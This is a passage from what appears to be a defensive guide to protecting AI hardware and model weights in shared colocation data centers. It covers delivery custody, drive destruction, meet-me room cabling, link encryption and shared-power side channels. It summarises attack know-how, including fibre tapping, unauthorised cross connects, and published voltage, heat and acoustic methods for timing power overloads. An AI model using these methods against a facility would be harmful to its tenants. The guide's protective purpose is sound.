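Large equipment comes in through the loading dock instead of the mantrap. Equinix's *Inbound Shipments to an IBX* requires this for all carriers' deliveries and for hand-carried items that won't fit through the front door. The tenant should give at least 24 hours' notice, with the carrier, tracking numbers, contents and cage number. The driver has to unload, because Equinix's staff may not move goods on or off a vehicle.

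Equinix's *Unannounced Shipments to an IBX* makes an exception for deliveries of up to five packages weighing no more than 27.2 kilograms (60 pounds) in total. The tenant must approve these before they go to its cage. A doctored spare part would easily fit within these limits, so the tenant should reject any parcel that doesn't match one of its purchase orders.

**Storage.** At Telehouse, security staff sign for a delivery and give it a reference number, and whoever collects it must quote the number and show ID. CoreSite lets any authorised person on the tenant's permission list collect a package, so if the list is long, many people may be able to collect it. Equinix keeps deliveries in a secured storage area for up to five business days. If the tenant hasn't collected a shipment after ten days, Equinix unpacks it, takes it to the cage and charges a fee, so the tenant can no longer check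 whether the crate arrived sealed.

Equinix may open a box even sooner if the tenant has asked it to scan the packing list and the list isn't on the outside. A tenant can avoid this by getting the list directly from the supplier. That copy is also better for checking the delivery, since nobody at the dock could have changed it.

The operator may hold the crates without accepting responsibility for them. QTS tells tenants that it is not a bailee (someone who holds another person's goods and legally owes a duty of care) and is not responsible for lost, misplaced or damaged shipments. The tenant should make sure its insurance covers goods at the dock and in storage.

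QTS also requires tenants to encrypt any data on equipment they ship to its buildings. A tenant that ships unencrypted data breaches its contract, and the usual cap on its liability doesn't apply to the resulting claims. An AI developer can avoid much of this risk by shipping its drives empty and loading the model weights over an encrypted connection once the servers are in a locked rack.

A delivery can take several trips in a freight lift, which splits up the equipment. At Telehouse, the lifts' weight limits range from 2,000 to 10,000 kilograms. If a server with eight GPUs weighs 130 kilograms, the smallest lifts could each carry 15 at a time, ignoring the weight of the trolleys. A delivery of 100 servers would then take seven trips, with 85 servers still at the dock after the first. The tenant would need at least three people: one at the dock, one in the lift and one upstairs.

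Operators ban cardboard from data halls because it burns and sheds dust, so tenants often have to unpack equipment in a shared room. One Telehouse building has an unpacking room on each of six floors, open at all hours to tenants with space on that floor. Telehouse warns tenants not to leave valuables there unattended.

A seal on the crate is no use after this point, so the tenant should ask the supplier to put a second, numbered seal on each server's case. The tenant should then check that seal and the serial number inside the enclosure. The serial number shows that the right machine arrived, while an intact seal suggests that nobody opened it on the way. Both checks are needed because the attacks on confidential computing described earlier involve adding a device to a genuine server.

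### A failed drive's route out

A failed drive may still hold readable data. In *Outbound Shipments from an IBX*, Equinix promises to track every item that leaves through the lobby but, at the dock, only items worth more than $1,000. A used drive may be worth less than that even if it holds valuable model weights, so the tenant needs its own list of drives and serial numbers.

Some badge holders also have permission to remove hardware from an Equinix building without a ticket, although they still need an order to take it out through the dock. The tenant should limit this permission to a few people. Expedient, an American operator, is stricter. Its staff check the quantity, make, model and serial number of all departing equipment, whether or not it leaves through the dock, unless it arrived that day. Tenants elsewhere could ask their operators to do the same.

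Manufacturers often want failed parts, including drives, back under warranty. A returned drive goes to a carrier and then a repair center, and the tenant may be unable to wipe it first because a broken drive may not respond to commands. Paying for a replacement and destroying the old drive is safer.

Equinix offers a disposal service that shreds solid-state drives into 10-millimetre pieces and hard disks into 20-millimetre pieces, then provides a certificate. An order takes about 30 days on average and can stay open for 90. Equinix asks customers to wipe drives before its technicians collect them, which again may not be possible. Equinix says the service covered 150 sites after a recent expansion, so it isn't available everywhere.

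A certificate can't show who handled the drive during those weeks. For drives that held weights, the tenant should ask for destruction on site, with one of its employees there to read the serial number and watch the drive being shredded. Some operators have the equipment. Markley's *Data Destruction & Recycling* lists a shredder and a degausser, which erases magnetic disks and tapes with a strong field. Degaussing doesn't reliably erase the solid-state drives that AI servers mostly use. A tenant that wants to bring its own equipment must ask first, since Equinix, for example, bans visitors from bringing magnets or electromagnetic devices.

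Custody is most likely to become unclear at these points:

| Handover | What can go wrong | Control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lorry to dock | The driver leaves before anyone counts the crates | A tenant's employee meets the lorry and checks the seals |
| Dock to storage | The operator holds the crates but accepts no liability | Same-day collection, and insurance that covers storage |
| Storage to unpacking room | The wrong person collects a crate | One named collector, with ID and a reference number |
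| Unpacking room to rack | The outer seals come off in a shared room | Seals on the server cases and a serial-number check in the enclosure |
| Rack to disposal | A technician removes a drive and nobody records it | A tenant's employee removes it and locks it in a safe in the enclosure |
| Disposal to shredder | The drive waits for weeks | Destruction on site while a tenant's employee watches |

### Counting the handovers for 100 servers

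Suppose a tenant receives 100 servers. If the operator handles the whole delivery through a shared dock, each server is handed over four times, from the driver to the dock staff, then to the storeroom staff, then to a technician who moves and unpacks it, and finally to the tenant's engineer. The tenant could instead have its engineer wait at the shared dock, or use a dedicated dock with its own staff.

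| Arrangement | Handovers per server | Total handovers | Server-nights in storage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared dock, operator stores for three nights and unpacks | 4 | 400 | 300 |
| Shared dock, tenant's engineer waiting | 2 | 200 | 0 |
| Dedicated dock, tenant's staff | 1 | 100 | 0 |

If one handover in 1,000 led to a lost or altered server, the chance of at least one such case would be 1 − 0.999ⁿ, where *n* is the number of handovers. That gives about 33% for the first arrangement, 18% for the second and 10% for the third. The error rate is invented, and real mistakes would probably affect a whole pallet at once, so these figures are useful only for comparing the arrangements.

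Having a few employees wait at the shared dock for a delivery removes half of the handovers and all of the nights in storage. A dedicated dock removes one more handover per server and keeps other tenants from seeing the delivery. Meeting the lorry at the shared dock is probably enough for a tenant that receives a large shipment only once or twice a year.

### Two authorities at CoreSite's LA1

CoreSite's LA1 data center is in One Wilshire, a Los Angeles tower whose landlord is the investment firm GI Partners. GI Partners renewed CoreSite's lease of 162,000 square feet and added another 17,000 (GI Partners, 2018). CoreSite rents out partial and full cabinets, cages and suites there. The tower also houses other data centers, according to BSM's *LA Carrier Hotel Upgrades for AI, Digital Highway*, so CoreSite's tenants may share the lobby with people CoreSite has never checked.

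Each company issues its own badges, so an impostor has to get past both companies' checks, but the badges expire at different times. A GI Partners visitor badge lasts seven days, while short-term access from CoreSite can last 90. A contractor on a 90-day job would need either 13 consecutive visitor badges or a permanent building badge, which lasts a year and could stay valid for nine months after the job ends.

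If the tenant then revokes the contractor's access at CoreSite, the contractor can't enter the data center but may still be able to enter the tower. The tenant should ask for both cancellations and confirm that GI Partners has made its own.

Hand-carried deliveries may come through the lobby, but anything that needs a dolly has to use the loading dock. GI Partners locks the dock and leaves its guard shack unstaffed from 7 p.m. to 5 a.m. For an overnight delivery, someone has to ask GI Partners' lobby guards to open the dock, and CoreSite still has to let the equipment into the data center. A tenant should schedule valuable deliveries for the daytime.

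If a crate disappears between the dock and CoreSite's door, the tenant may need records from both CoreSite and GI Partners, though its contract is probably only with CoreSite. Before signing, the tenant should ask where CoreSite's responsibility for a delivery begins, whose cameras cover the dock and freight lift, and whether CoreSite can get GI Partners' footage before the system records over it.

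### What labels, uniforms and crates reveal

Equinix doesn't disclose where customers' cages are, and it restricts photography to keep its customers anonymous. Tenants may put signs on private cages if Equinix approves. But Equinix asks tenants to label incoming packages with their company's name and a code that gives the building, floor and cage number, so anyone who reads a label at the dock can learn who the tenant is and where its cage is.

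Telehouse asks for package labels to include the company's name, a contact person and the tenant's location on the campus. QTS accepts either the customer's name or an identifier, depending on the site. A tenant should ask whether it can use a code name. Leaving the label blank is risky because operators such as Equinix may reject packages they can't identify.

Crates can reveal what a tenant is installing even if they don't carry the tenant's name. A manufacturer's logo shows whose hardware is arriving, and the size often suggests the model. Someone who counts eight crates, each holding one of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, knows that the tenant is adding 576 GPUs and nearly a megawatt of demand. Empty boxes in a shared waste area give away the same information until they are removed. Plain outer packaging helps, as does sending an employee to clear the boxes away.

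A uniform can identify the company that repairs the servers. At Telehouse, ladders must carry a tag with the company's name, and Equinix's *IBX Health and Safety Guide* requires signs wherever customers or contractors are working. These safety rules are sensible, but they also let passers-by see which contractor has access and when. The tenant can ask contractors to wear plain clothes with the operator's badge, and can keep project names off signs.

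A room's layout is harder to disguise. Closely packed racks, thick bundles of network cable and cooling pipes suggest an AI cluster, even to someone who glimpses them through an open suite door.

Removing names mainly protects against people who see the site only briefly, such as a visitor or a burglar looking for the most valuable cage. It protects much less against the operator's staff, who have the customer records, or neighbours who see the same engineers every week. One careless label can also undo this protection, because anyone who has matched the name to the cage will recognise later deliveries there, even in plain crates. If the tenant's lease has already been in the news, code names can't hide that the tenant is in the building, but they can make it harder to find out which room it uses and when new hardware arrives.

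## Protecting network cables in meet-me rooms and shared routes

Almost every AI cluster has a cable to the outside world, which leaves the tenant's enclosure through space that other people control. Even if the tenant guards its door and supervises its deliveries, someone could still steal data by tapping the cable in a tray above the corridor. Encryption makes the data unreadable to them, but it can't stop them from cutting the cable.

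### From the rack to the street

A short patch cable runs from the tenant's network switch to the panel at the demarcation point. Equinix builds this panel into each locked cabinet, so even in a shared room the tenant's end of the connection is behind a lock. In a cage, the panel is usually inside the mesh.

The operator's fibre then runs along a shared overhead tray to the meet-me room. The American operator Stack Infrastructure requires installers to run fibre inside inner-duct, a flexible tube tied to the tray (*Meet Me Room Policy, Rules, and Regulations*, 2025). Inner-duct protects fibre from knocks, but it isn't a security barrier.

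In the meet-me room, another cable joins the tenant's fibre to a port on the carrier's panel. The carrier's cable leaves the building through an underground pipe (conduit) and passes through access chambers in the street. Stack Infrastructure bans splices (joints between fibres) and coils of spare cable in these chambers. The company may want to keep the chambers tidy, but the rule also leaves fewer convenient places to tamper with a cable.

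| Stage | Who can normally touch the fibre | What the tenant can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rack to demarcation point | The tenant's staff, and anyone the tenant or operator lets into the enclosure | Control the door and inspect the panel |
| Overhead tray | The operator's technicians and cabling contractors, or anyone with a ladder and no one watching | Ask for a different route or a metal conduit |
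| Meet-me room | Technicians from the operator and every carrier there | Get the operator's rules into the contract |
| Entry conduit | The operator, the carriers and perhaps the landlord | Choose which entrance its cables use |
| Street | Carriers, utility crews and anyone who can open a chamber | Encrypt, and use a second route |

Some connections pass through a second shared room, the building meet-me room, where Equinix customers connect with companies in the same building that aren't Equinix customers. The tenant should ask who runs that room, because Equinix's rules may not apply there.

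### How a cross connect is ordered

An order for a cross connect normally starts when the party at the far end, often a carrier, issues a letter of authorisation that allows the installer to use one of that party's ports. The letter also lists the location, cabinet, panel and cable type, according to Expedient's *Cross Connects*.

The tenant uploads the letter of authorization to the operator's portal, chooses a port on its own panel and picks a date. According to Equinix's *Order Cross Connects with a Letter of Authorization (LOA)*, only people with a particular permission can place the order. The tenant should give that permission to very few people, since anyone who has it can order a new route into the tenant's network.

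Stack Infrastructure won't connect a client to a carrier's port without a letter of authorization (LOA), but Equinix also accepts orders without one. For these orders, according to Equinix's *Ordering Cross Connects Without an LOA*, the customer selects the other party from a list and enters the details of both ends. The instructions don't include a step for the other party to approve the order. A tenant should ask Equinix what would happen if a stranger ordered a cable to the tenant's panel, and should keep unused switch ports turned off in case such a cable is connected.

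Equinix (2026) told customers at its Manila sites that only its own operations team may do cross connect work, and that tenants may run cables only inside their private cages. For an extra fee, an Equinix technician will also connect the panel to the tenant's switch. A tenant with staff nearby should make this connection itself, so that the technician has no reason to handle its equipment.

Equinix also sells a light check, which measures the signal on the finished cable and confirms that the transmitting and receiving fibres are the right way round. The check is worth buying because it gives the tenant a baseline for later readings.

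### Wrong and forgotten connections

A wrong connection can start with a typing error. On a network engineers' mailing list in 2019, a customer complained that Equinix kept connecting its cables to "random" ports, even though its letters gave the exact ones. Schmidt (2019) advised ordering through the portal so that nobody would have to copy port numbers from a PDF by hand. This is one customer's experience, but Equinix's *Digital LOA* acknowledges that manual letters can be misinterpreted. When a customer creates a digital letter, Equinix checks the data and reserves the port.

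A cable plugged into the wrong port usually doesn't work, which is inconvenient but harmless. The mistake is more serious if the port is live, because the cable could connect the tenant's switch to someone else's network. Encryption with authentication prevents this, since the two devices exchange traffic only if both have the right keys.

Tenants leave forgotten connections behind when they cancel a carrier's service but not the cable. At Equinix, the tenant has to request removal and pay for at least another 30 days. Even then, the patch cable between the panel and the tenant's switch stays in place unless the tenant orders its removal separately, according to Equinix's *Cross Connects FAQs*. Cologix checks a departing customer's cross connects for live traffic and won't disconnect them until the customer confirms that the traffic has stopped. This prevents accidental outages but can leave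 a forgotten cable connected for longer.

Operators' records can also have gaps. When Equinix audited three Manila data centers in 2025 to bring them into line with its standards, it warned customers that any cabling it couldn't audit wouldn't appear in the portal. A tenant that checked only the portal could miss a cable. Once or twice a year, tenants should compare their invoices, the portal's list, the cables plugged into their panels and the active ports on their switches. If the invoices list 12 connections and the panel has 13 cables, someone should trace the extra one before unplugging it.

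### Interception, disconnection and labels

An attacker can tap a fibre without cutting it, because a bent fibre leaks some of its light. In *Discussion of Ethernet Link Security for Inter-Datacenter Interconnection*, Cheng and Wang (2026) consider this a threat to links between AI sites, where the cable runs through open country or city streets. They work for the carrier China Mobile and want a new encryption standard, so they have some reason to stress the danger, but the method is well known. Cables in an overhead tray in a shared building are also exposed.

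The tenant may be able to detect a tap from a lasting drop in the light its equipment receives. Dirt on a connector or a knocked cable can cause the same drop, but an unexplained change is still a good reason to inspect the route. A careful attacker might take too little light to notice, so a steady reading doesn't prove that nobody is tapping the cable.

Disconnection is more likely, and is probably caused more often by accident than by attack. Equinix promises that a cross connect will be available 99.99% of the time, which allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year. When a tenant reports a fault, Equinix tests only the connection between the two demarcation points. If that connection works, the tenant pays for the test and has to look for the problem in its own equipment or its carrier's.

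The harm from a cut cable depends on what the cable carries. An inference cluster stops serving users as soon as it loses its last outside link. A training cluster in a single room might keep running for hours without an outside link, but if half of it is in another hall, cutting the links between the halls could stop the whole job.

Someone can also learn who connects to whom without accessing the data. Stack Infrastructure requires each cable label to show the room, rack, panel and port at both ends, and carriers must add their name and circuit number. Technicians need this information to avoid unplugging the wrong cable. But anyone who can read the labels and knows which room a tenant uses can work out that tenant's carriers and partners, and which cables to cut. A letter of authorisation contains much of the same information, so the tenant should store it as carefully as a floor plan.

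### What link encryption hides

Three kinds of encryption can protect the data on a cable outside the enclosure. MACsec encrypts Ethernet frames, the small blocks of data that pass between two directly connected devices. IPsec encrypts traffic between two gateways, however many other devices lie between them. With optical encryption, the module that turns electrical signals into light also scrambles the whole stream of bits.

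| Method | Where the data is readable again | What someone tapping the fibre still learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MACsec | In every device along the route | Device addresses, the size and timing of frames, and some control messages |
| IPsec | At the gateway at the far end | The gateways' addresses, and the size and timing of packets |
| Optical encryption | In the device beyond the far module | That the link exists and is switched on |

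Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* points out that each device along the route decrypts MACsec traffic, so the tenant has to trust them all. MACsec therefore suits a direct fibre between two of the tenant's own switches. If a carrier's or operator's switch handles the traffic on the way, IPsec is safer. The article promotes Rambus, which sells designs for all these kinds of encryption except the optical one, but its description of MACsec's limits is uncontroversial.

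MACsec and IPsec normally leave the volume and timing of traffic visible. A training run exchanges data in regular bursts, so an eavesdropper could tell when the run started, when it stopped and perhaps how often it saved its progress. An extension to MACsec hides more of this pattern but adds delay and needs more chip space, according to *New requirements and challenges of network link security*, a 2024 presentation to an IEEE standards group. Optical encryption also covers the gaps between frames, so someone tapping the fibre can't easily tell a busy link from an idle one.

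Cheng and Wang also warn that MACsec doesn't protect some control messages, including those that tell a device to pause. AI networks use these messages to avoid congestion, so an attacker who could forge them might slow the cluster without reading any data. None of the three methods keeps the link working after a cut.

Two devices need a shared key before they can encrypt anything, and some methods for agreeing on one now look weaker. Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, disclosed that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies don't name the affected methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

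The NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, advised owners of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. It also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications and that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*). Someone who records a model's encrypted weights today might be able to decrypt them in a few years. The model may have lost much of its value by then, but the training data could still be sensitive.

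An AI tenant buying link encryption should ask whether the equipment supports post-quantum key agreement now or could after a software update. For MACsec between two of its own switches, the tenant can also load a strong shared secret into both by hand. This avoids the vulnerable key agreement step but takes more work on a large network.

### Why a cluster split between rooms is harder to protect

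During training, GPUs repeatedly calculate how the model's weights should change and combine their results. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, lists three kinds of data that pass between machines: the results of these calculations, called gradients; updates to the weights; and checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model in progress. Someone who captured a full checkpoint would have the model as it stood when that copy was saved.

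This traffic stays inside the tenant's enclosure if the whole cluster is there. But if the tenant takes one room now and another next year, traffic between the rooms crosses shared cable trays, and at Cologix any connection a customer orders has to go through the meet-me room. The two-terabyte model described earlier would cross one 800-gigabit link in only 20 seconds.

The tenant can make its internet connection much slower than that. Guo and Tomlinson suggest that high-security sites could limit how fast data leaves through their gateways. At one gigabit per second, the same model would take nearly four and a half hours to transfer, which gives the tenant time to notice. The links between two halves of a cluster can't have such a limit because training depends on their speed, so they need stronger protection than the internet link, even though tenants may think of them as internal.

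Large AI companies already spread their clusters across buildings. Meta's *10x Backbone* (2025) describes work on extending clusters across several data centers. Its *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes a one-gigawatt cluster that will span several buildings and connect tens of thousands of GPUs. Meta uses MACsec between the network layers that join its regions, but doesn't mention encryption on the links from each building to those layers. A tenant in a shared building has less control over its routes than Meta does, so it should encrypt every link that leaves a room.

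The best way to protect cables is to keep them off shared routes. Before signing, a growing tenant should ask for an option on the adjoining space and permission to run cables through the wall between the two spaces. Equinix will install extra trays inside a private cage on request, so a tenant that expands within one enclosure can keep its cluster cables off the shared trays.

### What encryption costs at these speeds

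MACsec adds 32 bytes to each frame, so the share of bandwidth it uses depends mainly on frame size. Cheng and Wang put that share at more than 30% for the smallest frames, which are 64 bytes long. According to the 2024 presentation, such frames leave 72.4% of the link usable. Both figures are consistent with 32 added bytes, but the second also seems to include the 20 bytes that Ethernet needs between frames: (64 + 20) ÷ (64 + 20 + 32) = 72.4%.

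Larger frames make the cost much smaller. Suppose a tenant divides 16,000 GPUs equally between two halls and each GPU has a 400-gigabit connection:

- To carry all the traffic from 8,000 GPUs at full speed, the tenant would need 3.2 petabits per second between the halls, or 4,000 links of 800 gigabits.
- Meta typically provides about 1/4.5 of full capacity between a building's network and the layer above it. At that ratio, the tenant would need about 889 links.

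| Frame size | Share of each link still usable with MACsec | Extra links needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 64 bytes | 72.4% | 339 |
| 1,518 bytes | 98.0% | 19 |
| 4,096 bytes | 99.2% | 7 |

Cheng and Wang argue that network designers should plan for the smallest frames because they can't be sure what sizes will arrive. That seems too cautious for a tenant that runs only its own training jobs, which move data mostly in large blocks. An overhead of 1% or 2% is more realistic, and it is well worth accepting to keep the weights unreadable in a shared cable tray.

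The added delay is also small between halls. The 2024 presentation gives a figure of more than 100 nanoseconds on a 400-gigabit link, about as long as light takes to travel through 20 metres of fibre. That adds about 7% to the travel time between halls 300 metres apart by cable, and less than 0.1% over 30 kilometres.

Inside the cluster, the cables are much shorter and data may pass through several switches, so the delay matters more. According to the presentation, MACsec can't meet the performance needs of these connections. This is another reason to keep the cluster in one enclosure, where walls can protect traffic that encryption would slow down.

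The equipment for MACsec may cost more than the bandwidth it uses. Adding MACsec to a network without it can mean replacing switches or their chips, according to *Follow-up Discussion of Ethernet Link Security for Datacenter interconnection* (Cheng, Wang and Li, 2025). Replacing only the plug-in optical modules would be easier. Cheng and Wang thought fitting MACsec into these modules would be difficult, but Marvell's *MACsec for scale-across networking* announces chips that do it. Because this claim comes from the seller, a buyer should test the chips with its own switches first.

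### Eight questions about a room you may never see

Because tenants are unlikely to see the room for themselves, NPSA's *Meet-me room risks for users* (2023) gives them eight topics to discuss with the operator. Stack Infrastructure's published rules answer some of them:

| NPSA's topic | What Stack Infrastructure's rules provide | What a tenant should still ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access control | An escort for everyone, a log of badge use, approved work plans and an inspection before activation | Does anyone compare the badge log with the work plans? |
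| Screening | Advance approval from the carrier or client that the visitor works for | Who checks the visitor's background, and what would rule someone out? |
| Intrusion detection and cameras | Cameras in the room, with recordings kept for 93 days | Does anyone watch them live? |
| Searches on entry and exit | A ban on photographs, but no search rule specific to the room | May visitors bring phones, and do guards check tools and parts? |
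| Types of rack | Racks or locking cabinets, as the operator decides | Will the tenant's connections be in a locked cabinet? |
| Rack locking | Security staff open carriers' racks and must be present | Who has master keys, and how often does someone check the locks? |
| Anonymous racks | Detailed labels on cables, with the carrier's name | Can the labels use codes that outsiders can't match to a tenant? |
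| Destruction of old equipment | No procedure, except that staff dispose of anything left behind | Who destroys retired equipment that may hold keys or network addresses? |

Access control matters most for an AI tenant, because a technician permitted to work on one carrier's panel can reach many others. NPSA asks how the operator verifies that the work matches the order. An escort who doesn't understand cabling may not notice if a technician plugs into the neighbouring port, so inspecting the work afterwards matters as much as escorting the technician.

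Since the tenant can't inspect the room, it should ask for evidence as well as promises. The operator could provide the complete record of one recent visit, including the request, approval, badge log and inspection, with other customers' names removed. It could also photograph the tenant's own panel after each job.

### How operators' rules differ

EdgeConneX allows people into its meet-me rooms only with an escort it has arranged. EdgeConneX or its agent makes every connection unless it gives someone else written permission, and visitors need approval to lift a floor tile. Stack Infrastructure also escorts everyone, but it publishes much more detail. It asks for 48 hours' notice of routine visits, but in an emergency a visitor can hand staff a written explanation on arrival. Its operations team still has to approve the visit, but an emergency is a good pretext for an impostor, so tenants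 should ask whether the team phones the carrier to confirm.

Stack Infrastructure's clients don't normally touch their own panels in the meet-me room, though the company can make exceptions. Cologix manages every connection outside a customer's cabinet or cage and bans customers from linking to one another by Wi-Fi or mobile network. Such links would bypass its cables and records.

These restrictions reduce the number of people who handle the cables but make tenants rely more on the operator's technicians. A dishonest technician could make an unauthorised connection and also sign the inspection. Large tenants should ask for different people to make the connections and inspect them.

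### Separate routes, conduit, private rooms and dark fibre

Encrypting every link that leaves the enclosure should come first, because it protects the data along the whole route, including the parts in the street that no operator guards. The other measures mostly protect against disconnection or limit what people can learn from the cables.

**Separate entry routes.** A tenant can order two connections that leave its enclosure in different directions, use different meet-me rooms if the building has them, and reach the street on different sides of the building. If each is down 0.01% of the time and the failures are independent, both would be down at the same time for about a third of a second a year. If they share a tray, a single accident can cut both. Two carriers may also rent space in the same duct, so buying from different companies doesn't guarantee separate routes. The tenant should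 ask for maps of both routes and check them again after major building work.

For an inference cluster, a second cable route is probably the best use of money after encryption. A training cluster that fits in one enclosure may not need one, but a cluster split between halls needs at least two separate routes between them. Meta can spread over several switches the links between its regions, so one failure removes only part of the capacity.

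**Hardened conduit.** The operator can run the tenant's fibre through a metal pipe with sealed or locked access points, a simpler form of the protected cabling that governments use for secure rooms. The pipe slows down anyone trying to tap or cut the cable, hides its labels and prevents accidental damage. For encrypted links, the main benefit is protection against cutting. The tenant needs the operator's cooperation to install it. Stack Infrastructure, for example, manages all new conduit into its meet-me rooms. Conduit is most worthwhile on short stretches, such as a corridor between two halls.

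A tenant with a large hall or a whole building may be able to bring carriers directly into its own private meet-me room. Other tenants' technicians then have no reason to be near its panels, and the tenant can set the rules on escorts, cameras and labels. But the tenant has to supply escorts at any hour and persuade carriers to install equipment for a single customer. Cologix forbids customers to run meet-me rooms in their space, so a tenant that wants one should get the provider's agreement before signing.

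**Dark fibre** is fibre that a carrier leases without any equipment attached, so the tenant connects its own devices at both ends. No carrier switch handles the traffic, so dark fibre suits MACsec or optical encryption between sites. It may still share ducts with other cables, and the carrier's crew may have to open the cable to repair a cut. The tenant should ask the carrier to report every repair, then measure the link's optical loss after each one and investigate any increase that the new splice doesn't explain.

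## Limiting what shared power and cooling reveal or disrupt

A tenant's servers often share power lines and cooling systems with those of other tenants. Even if the tenant encrypts its network traffic, a neighbour may be able to use this shared equipment to estimate how hard the tenant's servers are working. A fault or malicious act elsewhere in the building can also shut those servers down.

### What tenants share behind the walls

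Grid electricity first reaches an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries keep the servers running until the generators start. The UPS feeds one or more power distribution units (PDUs), which divide the supply among the racks. *Exploiting a Thermal Side Channel for Power Attacks in Multi-Tenant Data Centers* (Islam, Ren and Wierman, 2017) says that one PDU typically serves a few tens of racks. Many colocation operators install UPS units of 100 to 200 kilowatts, each feeding one or a few PDUs.

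The cooling system gets power through its own path from the grid connection. In an air-cooled hall, air handlers blow cold air towards the racks, and chillers elsewhere cool the water that the air handlers use.

A wall changes who can walk up to a rack, but not which PDU feeds it. The usual arrangements are roughly these:

| Enclosure | Electrical equipment the tenant shares | Cooling equipment the tenant shares |
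| --- | --- | --- |
| Mesh cage | Often the PDU and UPS, plus the generators and grid connection | The room's air, the air handlers and the chillers |
| Private suite | Sometimes the PDU, often the UPS, plus the generators and grid connection | The chillers and main pipes, and sometimes the air handlers |
| Whole hall | The grid connection, often the generators and sometimes the UPS | The chillers and main pipes |

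Buildings differ, so the tenant should ask for the single-line diagram, which shows what supplies power to each rack, and for a similar drawing of the cooling.

A tenant's exposure through shared power may depend more on its size than on whether it rents a cage or a private suite. One 120-kilowatt AI rack would use more than half of a 200-kilowatt UPS, so a tenant with several such racks probably doesn't share its PDUs. A small inference cluster in an ordinary cage is more likely to share a PDU with other tenants.

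### Why operators sell more power than they have

Tenants rarely all need their maximum power at the same time, so operators often sell more than their equipment can deliver. Islam, Ren and Wierman put the industry average at 120% of capacity, so an operator with 200 kilowatts would sell 240. Contracts typically limit each tenant to about 80% of its allowance in normal use and permit the full amount only occasionally.

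An AI tenant can unintentionally upset this arrangement. Suppose it rents 120 of those 240 kilowatts, and the other tenants use 75% of their 120, the average in the researchers' simulation. If the AI tenant trains at full power, the total is 120 + 90 = 210 kilowatts, which is more than the equipment can supply. If it uses 80% of its allowance, the total is 96 + 90 = 186 kilowatts, which the equipment can supply. A tenant that plans to train for weeks should therefore rent 1.25 times the power its servers draw (1 ÷ 0.8), or negotiate the right to use its full allowance continuously.

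A malicious tenant could cause an overload by using its full allowance when its neighbours are busy, possibly without ever breaking its contract. An overload of about five minutes can trip a circuit breaker in a building with no spare equipment.

A building with two complete sets of power equipment can carry the extra load, but it loses its protection against a failure. Islam and colleagues estimate that this makes an outage about 280 times as likely for as long as the overload lasts. Their reasoning is as follows:

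- Such a building is normally without power 0.005% of the time. If the two sets fail independently, each is down √0.00005, or about 0.71%, of the time.
- During an overload, neither set can carry everything alone, so the failure of either one causes an outage. The chance of that is about 1.41%, or 280 times 0.005%.

If overloads lasted for 5% of the year, expected downtime would rise from 0.44 to 6.59 hours a year. This is only a rough estimate, because the 5% is an assumption and two sets in one building may not fail independently.

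### Three ways to estimate a neighbour's load

To time an overload, the attacker has to know when its neighbours are busy, but it can't see their meters. Mohammad Islam, Shaolei Ren and colleagues studied three side channels that could reveal this. In each study, the attacker is an ordinary tenant with its own servers on the shared power equipment, and it doesn't tamper with the building. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the overload lasted at least five minutes, even if no outage followed.

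**Heat.** Some of the hot air from a server drifts to racks a few metres away. Islam, Ren and Wierman simulated a room with 42 racks belonging to other tenants and six belonging to an attacker, who had a temperature sensor on each of the six. When the attacker struck whenever the temperature was high, it caught only 3.9% of the opportunities for an overload. When it also used a rough model of the room's airflow, it estimated the neighbours' total power with an average error of about 3% and caught 54%. The error was small partly because much of the neighbours' load never changed.

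**Voltage.** A server's power supply switches on and off tens of thousands of times a second, which leaves a slight ripple in the voltage on the shared line. The ripple grows as the server draws more power. In *Ohm's Law in Data Centers*, Islam and Ren (2018) connected 13 Dell servers to one PDU and assigned them to three victims and an attacker. Over 12 hours, the ripple followed each victim's power use with a correlation of 0.90 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. Islam and Ren could tell the victims apart because different models of power supply switch at different rates.

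**Sound.** Cooling fans spin faster when servers work harder, so their noise can reveal a tenant's load. For *Why Some Like It Loud* (2018), Islam, Yang and colleagues put four microphones in a university data center. One victim was a real rack of 20 servers, and two loudspeakers played recorded fan noise to simulate the others. The researchers had to filter out the air conditioning, which was louder than the servers, and then separate the remaining sources.

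| | Heat | Voltage | Sound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test on real equipment | None | 13 servers for 12 hours | One rack and two loudspeakers for 24 hours |
| Simulation | The room, its airflow and the attacks | A year of attacks, and a larger power system | A year of attacks |
| Opportunities caught | 54% | 64% | 54% |
| Attacks that caused an overload | 53% | 50% | 48% |
| Range | A few metres | Servers on the same PDU | A few metres |

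The success rates all come from simulation. For voltage and sound, the researchers cut their recordings into short pieces and shuffled them to create a year of data. The hardware tests support the narrower conclusion that a tenant can track a neighbour's load in a small installation.

Voltage is the most worrying channel for a tenant with solid walls, because walls and distance make no difference if the servers share wiring. But large data centers use three-phase power, which Islam and Ren only simulated, using 50 copies of the recordings from their small system. The attack worked slightly less well in the simulation, and in the layout they studied, the attacker needed a rack on each of three groups of circuits.

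Heat and sound are probably less useful against a modern AI cluster. Aisle containment limits how far hot air drifts, and liquid-cooled racks depend much less on fans and room air. In the 2017 simulation, the attacker was less accurate with containment but still did better than guessing. *Machine Learning Based Framework for Estimation of Data Center Power* (2020) revisited the acoustic channel with recordings that included noise from a working colocation center, but it too covered fan-cooled servers.

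The researchers suggest different defences for each channel. Aisle containment weakens the thermal channel, but varying the supply air temperature does little because the attacker can estimate that too. The operator could play masking noise against microphones or search for them. For the voltage channel, it could install filters or add electrical noise to the line. Reducing how much power the operator oversells helps against all three because it leaves fewer opportunities for an overload, but it also reduces revenue. The operator can also look for a tenant whose power peaks repeatedly coincide with other tenants' peaks.

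### What a training run shows on a power meter

Most tenants run many unrelated jobs, so the rises and falls in their power use partly cancel out. During AI training, thousands of GPUs work in step, so their power use rises and falls together.

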